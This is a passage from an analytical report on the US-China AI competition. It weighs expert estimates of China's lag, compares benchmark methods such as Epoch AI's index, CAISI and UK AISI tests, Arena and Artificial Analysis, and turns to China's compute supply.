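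Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, has tried to reassure such countries. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* quotes a speech in which he said American companies would build AI infrastructure for them and added, "it's yours." Owning a data centre protects a country from some kinds of pressure, but it does not guarantee access to a model whose weights stay with an American company.

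In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht thinks mutual dependence is a better basis for trust. Allies would supply something the United States needs and, in return, participate closely in the American stack. He accepts that this would give them less unconditional assurance than the old alliances did. The Netherlands and Japan could bargain on those terms because American chipmaking relies on their equipment and materials. Many of the poorer countries that Chinese companies are courting have much less to offer.

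## Analysts who see a steady lead or reject the idea of a race

Other observers share Bajraktari's impression that China is catching up. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), an Associated Press report from September, cited a Stanford study and other sources for the view that China appeared to be erasing the American lead that year. It also quoted Samm Sacks, a specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calling the gap "narrow and fragile", which does not necessarily mean it is narrowing. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributed the catching up largely to efficiency. Chinese labs have less compute and have learned to do more with it, so distillation is only part of the explanation.

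Many specialists disagree with Sullivan and Bajraktari. Some think the US lead is holding or about to grow, and others think it is a mistake to rank the two countries on one scale.

### A steady lead that depends on American chips

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is staying about six to eight months behind the United States in AI. He said this in the council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview published on 31 July 2026, two weeks after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. He considers K3 probably the most capable Chinese model. Moonshot compared K3 to Anthropic's Fable, but McGuire cited a joint American and British government assessment that put K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

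"China is not falling further behind," he said, but it is becoming more reliant on American technology to keep up. He cites how Moonshot built K3 and what it takes to run it. According to the White House, Moonshot trained K3 using banned American chips in Thailand and data taken from American models. K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer, and American companies make almost all of the chips that can run it. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models cost.

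McGuire's best argument is that Chinese companies' position can weaken even if their lag stays the same. If they need more American chips and data each year just to stay six to eight months behind, Washington gains more power to hold them back. He therefore wants to cut them off from American compute. He argues that distillation replaces only part of the training process, and that they still need the chips for the rest.

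He has better evidence for the size of the lag than for the growing reliance, which he illustrates mainly with one model. At least one Chinese company, the food-delivery business Meituan, trained a model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. By the end of June that model, LongCat 2.0, was among the three most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. LongCat shows that a Chinese company can build a widely used model without Nvidia, but popularity is a poor guide to ability, so it does not prove that Chinese chips are good enough to stay within eight months of the frontier.

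McGuire also has an institutional interest. A Council on Foreign Relations podcast introduces him as a former deputy senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council staff. He worked there in 2024, when Sullivan ran it, and now argues for a stricter version of the policy that Sullivan defends. The government has been loosening that policy. In November a House committee said the government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline that the Council on Foreign Relations lists. If McGuire is right about what holds China back, those chips should help it maintain its position or narrow the gap.

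### Reasons to expect a larger lead

People who expect the American lead to grow usually cite chips first. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire predicted that Nvidia's best chip would pull further ahead of Huawei's over the following two years.

Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, used to believe that China was better placed in the long run. He calls China an "engineering state" that can build big things quickly, and contrasts it with a "lawyerly" United States. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of electricity generation since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. China also has more researchers and a more coordinated plan for putting AI to work. Wang thought that if China ever overcame its one great constraint, compute, it would have almost every other advantage.

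By November 2026 he had changed his mind, as he explained in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The gap in compute was still widening. Chinese labs had to rent or smuggle the best chips while Beijing pressed them to buy domestic ones. He thought the domestic chips would need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. The labs' founders also had to worry about their own government, which had turned on Jack Ma of Alibaba in 2020. And the Chinese economy was weak, with the main share index down 12% since January while American shares had risen by about 10%.

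Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months. He says the gap in compute is widening, but gives no earlier estimate of the lead in models for comparison. More compute will lengthen that lead only if it keeps producing better models and Chinese labs cannot make up the difference through efficiency or distillation. He writes that distillation has kept them close "for a while", which may mean he expects it to become harder.

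Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, predicted more directly on 27 November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed cites export controls, Chinese chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. But nine months is only one month more than the top of McGuire's range, and rough estimates like these can easily be wrong by a month. Those who call the lead steady and those who expect it to grow mostly agree on its current size.

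### Whether being first matters

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, doubts that anyone can win the race. "I don't think there is a finish line," he said in Sweet's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), an interview published eleven days before the forum.

Furman suggests that AI companies may be like carmakers that keep raising their cars' top speed, from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. A racing driver would care about the difference, but most people would be happy with a car that goes 100. If AI develops this way, the companies at the frontier will compete for a shrinking group of customers who need the very best model. He presents this as an open question.

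Furman also doubts that a leading AI company can lock in its customers. Facebook became dominant partly because people had to join the network their friends used. Nobody has to use ChatGPT because a friend does, and so far it is fairly easy to switch between chatbots. A country whose companies lead in AI may therefore find it hard to turn a few months' head start into lasting dominance. He expects China and the United States to learn from each other's advances and copy them.

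He makes two exceptions. In cybersecurity and military espionage, having the best model is "really important", and the second best may not be good enough. Where the frontier is also affects which companies are worth the most, and so who gets rich from owning them.

The first exception covers much of what a national security adviser worries about, and Sullivan also sees no finish line, so he and Furman disagree less than it might seem. The comparison with cars works well for ordinary uses, such as drafting emails. It is less apt for difficult work, because a slow car eventually arrives, but a weaker model may never finish a task that a stronger one can do. Furman accepts that some cutting-edge research needs the best models. If that includes AI research, a small lead might grow even though customers are free to switch, as in the self-improvement scenario that Sullivan and Feldman described.

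### Two countries with different aims

Kyle Chan of Brookings and R. David Edelman of MIT, who was the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, object to the idea of a race because they think the US and China want different things. On the June 2026 Brookings podcast, Chan said the idea "flattens everything".

According to Chan, American companies are competing with each other to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any mental task a person can, and this is why they spend so much on data centres. He described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", because it takes AI very seriously but mainly wants to use it in factories, hospitals, schools, drug research and government services, much as it used computers and the internet.

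Edelman added that AGI would make a poor finish line even for the Americans. People don't agree on what counts as AGI, and some could argue it already exists. He thinks a country gains power by spreading AI through its economy, so a model with perfect test scores is worth little if it stays in a lab or companies won't pay for it. He estimated the American lead at "three months, six months, 18 months", depending on whom you ask, and didn't seem to think the answer mattered much.

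Both men nevertheless expect the United States to stay ahead at the frontier. Edelman credits its openness, its investors and its ability to attract talent from around the world. He also thinks the largest American technology companies probably have more spare cash than the Chinese state can direct towards AI, though he invited others to check the sums. Chan sees no way for Chinese labs to match American spending on compute and experiments. In written testimony to Congress in April, he noted that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

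Chan expects China to innovate faster in physical AI, which includes robots, drones and self-driving vehicles. Chinese companies already make the sensors, motors and batteries, and China has by far the largest manufacturing industry in which to use the robots. The robots collect data that helps engineers improve the next generation. A single estimate of who is ahead would leave out both this advantage and how much the two sides depend on each other. Many American developers like Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, while many Chinese developers prefer Anthropic's Claude.

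This is a convincing argument against using one number for the whole competition, but it doesn't show that there is no race. Edelman himself said that the idea of a race is more of an after-the-fact justification for policy in the United States and "more baked into the dynamic in China". If Beijing thinks it is racing, Washington has to take that into account even if it rejects the term. Chan also wants the United States to keep its lead in cyber capabilities, the same exception Furman makes. In Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), recorded five weeks later, he described the US-China contest as arguably a bigger AI race than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

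Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the idea of a race. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he called the common belief that China would refuse to slow down, and would win if America slowed down, "complete BS".

### How Chinese experts assess the gap

The most detailed estimate from a Chinese lab, and one of the most pessimistic, comes from DeepSeek. In July 2026 the Chinese financial news service Yicai published Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, which reported on the minutes of a DeepSeek investor meeting. According to the minutes, DeepSeek believed it was about 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, two to three times Sullivan's figure, and hoped to reduce the gap to between three and six months.

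Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told the investors that computing power explained every difference between the two countries in talent, models and applications. He said DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the leading American companies' computing power. But the largest models had about ten times as many active parameters (those a model uses for any one piece of text) as China's most advanced models. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding on computing power.

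Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Yicai published its report. Two days later, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek had suspended its second fundraising round, days after comments widely attributed to Liang spread online. The timing suggests the company took the leak seriously, but it does not prove the comments were accurate. Liang was also speaking to investors, which gave him a reason to present the gap as something money could fix.

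Even if the minutes are genuine, they don't contradict McGuire. DeepSeek was estimating its own lag, while McGuire was estimating the lag of the best Chinese model, which he thought was probably Moonshot's. The two accounts also differ on Huawei, but McGuire was comparing single chips, while the minutes describe one of Huawei's newest systems, which links many chips together, as comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. The minutes give production capacity as the main limit. DeepSeek works closely with Huawei, so it has an interest in a favourable comparison.

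The minutes count against part of Chan's account. They describe a path to AGI that runs through reasoning, agents and continuous learning to a "singularity" stage in which AI improves itself. Chan acknowledged that some Chinese founders talk about AGI. His description probably fits the Chinese government better than DeepSeek.

Li Cheng, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, accepts that the United States is ahead but thinks its lead could weaken for reasons that have little to do with who has the best model. In *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid 'structural challenges'*, Chow (2026) reported his argument that China's advantages in energy and industrial applications could erode the "moat" that protects America's lead.

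Chinese state media are more confident. Four days after the Harvard forum, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, and said more Chinese developers were matching DeepSeek's advances. That percentage can't be converted directly into months. The newspaper also had a patriotic reason to choose a measure that flattered China.

These assessments all accept that China is competing with the United States, although some Chinese experts object to what they see as American motives. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media report based on China's Global Times, cites their view that both sides of the American debate about slowing AI down want to contain China and preserve American dominance. This helps explain why Beijing might be suspicious of an American proposal for restraint,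 whatever the intent behind it.

### China's many capable labs

The writer Mehran Gul thinks comparing the best model from each country overlooks China's main strength. He argues that the US frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while China has dozens of companies that make competitive models. Some come from unexpected places. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai came from Tsinghua University. Xiaomi, which makes more than a hundred products, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic.

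Gul sees two advantages in this. China would stay close to the frontier even if one or two of its leading companies stumbled, and it is more likely to surprise its rivals, since few people outside China can keep track of so many labs. He doubts that one Chinese company will ever beat the top American labs at everything, but he thinks different companies might lead in different areas, as ByteDance has tried to do in video with its Seedance model.

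Having many labs protects China against one company's mistakes, but not against a shortage that affects them all. If Liang is right that compute is the main constraint, dividing scarce chips among dozens of companies makes it harder for any of them to train a model as large as the best American ones. Many of the labs may also depend on the same American chips and models, as McGuire argues. Competition among them should still lower prices and produce more experiments, which would matter most if Furman is right that most users don't need the best model.

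| View of the gap | Who holds it | What the view depends on | Position or interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Bajraktari | Chinese companies can copy AI and spread it cheaply, as they did other technologies | Runs a think tank whose founder invests in AI and defence |
| Narrowing | Osmonbekov | Chinese labs can keep getting more out of limited compute | Journalist |
| Narrowing | China Daily | Small differences in performance scores reflect real ability | State newspaper |
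| Could narrow | Liang | DeepSeek can obtain much more compute | Was raising money from investors |
| Steady | McGuire | Chinese labs can keep up only with American chips and data | Former official who worked on technology policy under Sullivan |
| Likely to widen | Wang; Ahmed | A growing gap in compute leads to a growing gap in models | Think-tank fellow; journalist |
| Wrong question | Furman | Most users can manage without the best model | Academic economist and former official |
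| Wrong question | Chan and Edelman | Countries gain more from using AI widely than from building it first | Researchers; Edelman is also a former official |
| Wrong question | Gul | Many good labs can matter more than one outstanding lab | Writer |

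## How the gap is measured and whether it has narrowed

Estimates of China's lag run from a few weeks to 18 months, and much of the disagreement is about measurement. Estimating the lag in months requires choosing a set of tests and a rule for when one model has matched another. Either choice can change the estimate by several months.

Most estimates measure the gap as the time between an American model first reaching a given score and the best Chinese model matching it. Two models rarely score exactly the same, so the result is usually a range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 about 157.3 points on its scale in data from September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, had 156.2 points, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, had 158.6. OpenAI therefore passed K3's level between those two releases, which puts K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when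 Moonshot released it in July.

The lag then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. If no Chinese model had beaten K3 by the Harvard forum on 5 October, the lag would have reached seven to eight months. Sullivan's "six months or so" lies between the two results, so the same data can be used to call him slightly too pessimistic or slightly too optimistic about the American lead.

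### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. As the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as ability increases. Each model has a single ability score. Epoch AI chooses the values that best predict models' actual results. This lets it compare models that took different tests, and a model gains little from doing well on a test that every strong model passes.

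Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024. As of December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag was about eight months and had recently been growing.

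The September 2026 data also cover the months that followed. The table below uses scores and release dates from these data for six models that were China's best when they came out.

| Chinese model | Released | Points behind the best American model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 2.7 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
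| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 7.6 | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 8.2 | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

By this measure, China fell further behind during 2025 and gained ground during the first half of 2026. But between December and May, the lag in months shrank while the gap in points grew, because American models were improving so quickly. K3 then reduced both the lag and the gap.

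These lags are measured on the day a Chinese model is released, when they are smallest. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, so a difference of a point or two between models means little.

### Why Epoch AI reports four months when its own trend implies seven

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. This comparison is a rough guide to the US-China gap, because nearly all the leading Chinese models in its 2025 data were open-weight and the frontier American ones were closed. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months and about 7 points. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months and 8 points.

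Four months seems too short for an 8-point gap. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to rise 8 points (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

Most of the difference comes from a generous rule for catching up. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates all the scores each time, to see how much they vary. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. An open model can therefore count as having caught up even when the closed model is probably better. Epoch AI notes that the average lag would be six months if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

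The remaining month probably comes from using a long-run average for the frontier's pace. The frontier rose from 150 points in August 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, or about 16.5 points a year. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes just under six months.

The rule also differs from the one behind the seven-month average for the two countries, which treats models within 1 point of each other as equal. The seven-month figure for 2023 to 2025 and the four-month figure for early 2026 are therefore not directly comparable, and they don't show that the lag nearly halved. The lag grew slightly compared with Epoch AI's earlier figure for open-weight models.

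### The American government's tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of AI models, using some private benchmarks. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking had been the best Chinese model when Moonshot released it the month before. CAISI also found that it improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1 and still trailed older American models such as GPT-5 on multi-step cyber and software tasks.

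In an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Its method, which comes from school and psychological testing, treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so the model succeeds half the time when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so a model could not do well overall just by being good at mathematics.

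CAISI rates models on a scale similar to chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, which is a large difference for eight months of progress.

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Epoch AI's data support this, with scores of 149.2 for DeepSeek V4 and 150 for GPT-5. But Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days before DeepSeek V4, scored 151. DeepSeek V4 was the best Chinese model that CAISI had tested, but Kimi K2.6 may have been slightly better. This probably explains some of the difference between CAISI's eight-month gap and the gap of five to six and a half months that K2.6's score implies.

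### Cyber tests and Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, has the clearest evidence of narrowing, though only for cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with earlier American models and puts the lag at four to seven months. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months.

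The lower end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The institute gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from February. The upper end comes from simulated company networks that a model has to attack on its own from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these networks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

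The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The latest American models in these comparisons are from February. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had recorded since it began testing in 2023. The institute warns that the narrower gap cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

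*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the most recent frontier models. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models had done so in six and seven.

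On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target's machine. The best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations cites this assessment for his six-month figure. Its text gives no figure in months, so he presumably took it from a chart that plots K3 against the American trend. That reading can only be rough, because ExploitBench alone determined K3's position on the chart. The results show that K3 clearly improved on earlier Chinese models in an important field but remained far behind the newest American ones.

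### What a gap of 3% means

The gap looks much smaller when measured in percentages. In April, Caixin Global (2026) summarised Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, as concluding that the performance gap had "largely closed". According to China Daily, the index found that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March and that models from the two countries had swapped places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025.

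The 2.7% figure appears to come from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. If the best American model were rated 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, the 39-point gap would be about 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

But the 2.7% figure depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point, because only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. By the usual formula, 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)), a 39-point lead means the American model wins about 56% of comparisons. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, that share would stay the same, but the gap would rise from 2.7% to 8.4% (39 ÷ 464).

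A 56% win rate is still a small lead. Most Arena voters ask ordinary questions and judge the answers quickly, so the result supports Furman's point that many people would hardly notice the difference between the best model and a slightly weaker one. It is much weaker evidence of how the models compare on tasks that take hours or that a voter can't check.

The figure of roughly 3% that China Daily reported in October comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives earlier figures from the same series. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over a year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. It reached about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The series seems to draw at least partly on LiveBench, a public ranking of language models.

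Percentages of test scores mean a little more than percentages of ratings, because a score of zero means no correct answers. But they depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's May results, DeepSeek V4 was level with GPT-5.5 on one maths benchmark, 3% behind on another, and 44% behind on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language. An average that includes many tests on which every model scores over 90% will show a small gap even if the gap on harder tests is large.

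If Bloomberg Intelligence used the same method throughout, its figures are still useful for the direction of change, and they show the gap narrowing rapidly from May to September. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. That is a shorter lag than any measured in the government tests.

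### Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index

Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap to within "weeks". Moonshot had published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the three, on 12. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps), and none tested cyber, biology or chemistry.

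The short estimates also came from the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 60, GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and K3 57. The blogger scaling01 calculated from these scores that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, but got 4.4 to 5.3 months using a preliminary ECI score for K3.

The blogger scaling01 argues that the difference arises mainly because Artificial Analysis sets the index's weights by hand and gave agents and short coding problems 58% of the total. Chinese labs have improved quickly in these areas. The blogger considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability, which seems fair. The shorter lag may even be more relevant to someone choosing a model for office work.

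Artificial Analysis also revises the index often. K3's score fell from 57 in July to 44 on version 4.3.2 because the test had become harder. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 51 on the same version.

Artificial Analysis made a bigger revision in October and was using version 5 by the 28th, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. Private questions now make up 60% of the score, and complex tasks for agents make up 55% (the categories overlap). In early November, VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis's new tests suggested Chinese open-weight models were weaker than previously estimated.

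### The gap in early December 2026

The American lead has grown since then. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reported that on 8 December every model in Artificial Analysis's top ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47, and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42.

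The article's comparison of this 18-point gap with a 4-point gap in January is misleading, because the January scores come from an older version of the index. The more recent change is better evidence. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. Version 5 of the index was already in use by late October, so a change in the tests is unlikely to explain much of the widening.

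The ECI shows a similar jump at the frontier. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record 174 points, and a week later it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. Epoch AI's September trend line had projected about 168 points for mid-November, with 174 at the top of its 90% range. K3's September score is almost 17 points below Fable 5.2's, about three times K3's distance from the frontier in July.

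A newer Chinese model may well have reduced that distance, and Epoch AI adjusts old scores as more results come in. For example, it gave GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4 points in the spring and 161.7 in September. But MiniMax-M4's position on the other index suggests that Chinese companies have not kept up with the American models released in the autumn. If K3 were still China's best model on the ECI, the lag in early December would be nine to ten months, slightly more than the nine months Ahmed gave in November as the most that Chinese models might fall behind.

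### How long China will need to match today's frontier

A backward-looking lag measures how long ago an American model first reached the level of China's current models. It doesn't measure how long China will take to match the newest American model, which depends on future progress. The two periods would be equal if both countries kept improving at the same steady rate. They differ when a new American model is much stronger than earlier ones, because its release can lengthen the time China needs to catch up but doesn't change when an older American model reached China's current level.

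Mythos Preview shows how projecting forward can give a longer lag than looking backward. Anthropic made the model available to selected organisations in April 2026, and the blogger scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161. K3 was well below that level in July, so Mythos Preview did not affect the backward-looking lag of about five months. But when scaling01 extended the trend in China's best models, the projected date for reaching 161 was March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's release. Using Moonshot's own, faster trend, the date was late December 2026, a lag of eight and a half months.

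A similar calculation gives a longer wait for Fable 5.2. If Chinese models start from K3's score in July 2026 and gain 14 points a year, they will reach 174 points in about 14 months, in September 2027. That is more than ten months after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. A better Chinese model than K3 or faster progress would bring the date forward. Chinese labs have sometimes progressed faster. For example, China's best ECI score rose at about 17 points a year from December 2025 to July 2026.

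Such forecasts can easily fail. In July, the blogger scaling01 used Artificial Analysis's scores to project that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if the trends continued, but did not trust the index or the projection. Within five months, the best Chinese models had dropped out of the index's top ten.

The UK institute cares about the gap because it gives cyber defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's frontier abilities. The forward-looking figure is the right one for that purpose. The institute's estimate of four to seven months comes from looking back at models that were already old, so defenders may have longer than that to prepare for the abilities of Mythos Preview or Fable 5.2. They can't count on the extra time, because one unusually good open-weight release could eliminate it.

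### Private tests

Developers can train a model on the public questions in a benchmark, or on very similar ones, and raise its score without making it much more useful. This seems to inflate the scores of Chinese models more than those of American ones. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about as good as American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which were private, it was eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its list beforehand, so it could not pick the benchmarks that made DeepSeek look worst.

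Epoch AI likewise notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its own figures may understate the lag. For example, scaling01 noted that K3's first results on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, were still behind those of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 also came second on AA-Briefcase, in which models produce spreadsheets and other office documents from thousands of input files. K3 was rated 1,543, just behind Fable 5 at 1,574, although it took nearly an hour per task. All of the tasks are private, so K3 was not simply trained to pass public tests. It was close to the frontier in some kinds of work and well behind in others.

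### Unreleased models

Outside testers can mostly measure only the models that companies release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch. Fable 5, a model of similar ability, went on general sale three and a half months after that February date. Counting from 24 February makes the American lead look longer.

Chinese companies also use their models before releasing them, so only the difference in delay affects the gap. The blogger argues that American labs test more thoroughly for safety and that this could add about a month to the lead. That is a guess, because there is no public record of when Chinese labs finish their models. If American companies are holding back their strongest models for longer than they used to, the gap between released models could narrow while the actual gap grows.

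### Uneven skills

A single index also hides large differences between skills. In CAISI's 2025 tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on one set of competition maths problems, slightly above GPT-5's 92%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%.

K3 is similarly uneven. According to scaling01, it beat every other model at designing attractive web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that can help a lab get more out of scarce chips. K3 was much weaker at advanced mathematics and cyberattacks. It is also less reliable on facts than its accuracy suggests. Artificial Analysis found that it answered 46% of factual questions correctly, up from 33% for Kimi K2.6, but that its hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer,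 rose from 39% to 51%.

Chinese models are clearly behind in cyber, according to the best evidence, and Furman thinks cyber is one of the areas where having the best model matters. But a company that wanted a model to make web pages or office documents could reasonably have concluded in July that the gap was almost gone.

### When the gap narrowed

The measures agree better about the direction of the gap once their dates are taken into account.

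| Measure | Earlier reading | Later reading | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight against closed | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly wider |
| Lag of China's best model, from Epoch AI's scores | 7.5 to 8 months (December 2025) | 4.4 to 5.3 months (July 2026) | Narrower |
| UK AISI, cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months (models of January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (models of April to June 2026) | Narrower |
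| Bloomberg Intelligence | 9% (May 2026) | About 3% (after September's DeepSeek release) | Narrower |
| Artificial Analysis | 12 points (about the end of October 2026) | 18 points (8 December 2026) | Wider |

The only sign of widening before the autumn is Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models. It compares a short period with an average over nearly three years, and its later figure predates K3. The other evidence suggests that China fell back in the second half of 2025, caught up between about December and July, and has fallen back again since.

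The gap had probably begun to widen before Sullivan and Bajraktari spoke. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra in September, and Epoch AI later gave it 169 points, almost 12 more than K3. But people following the news that week had good reason to think China was catching up, because Bloomberg Intelligence's latest figure showed the smallest gap on record and K3 was less than three months old. By early December, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were available and Artificial Analysis's top ten included no Chinese model, so it was more reasonable to think China was falling behind.

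## How much computing power China has

Sullivan's explanation for the American lead depends on his estimates of China's chip supply. He puts China's own output at 4%, and the total closer to 40% with smuggling and remote access. The 4% figure is about right for computing power, though not for the number of chips. The 40% figure looks too high. The best estimates suggest that Chinese companies can use about a sixth or a seventh as much compute as the United States has, and that roughly two thirds of the compute available to them comes from foreign chips.

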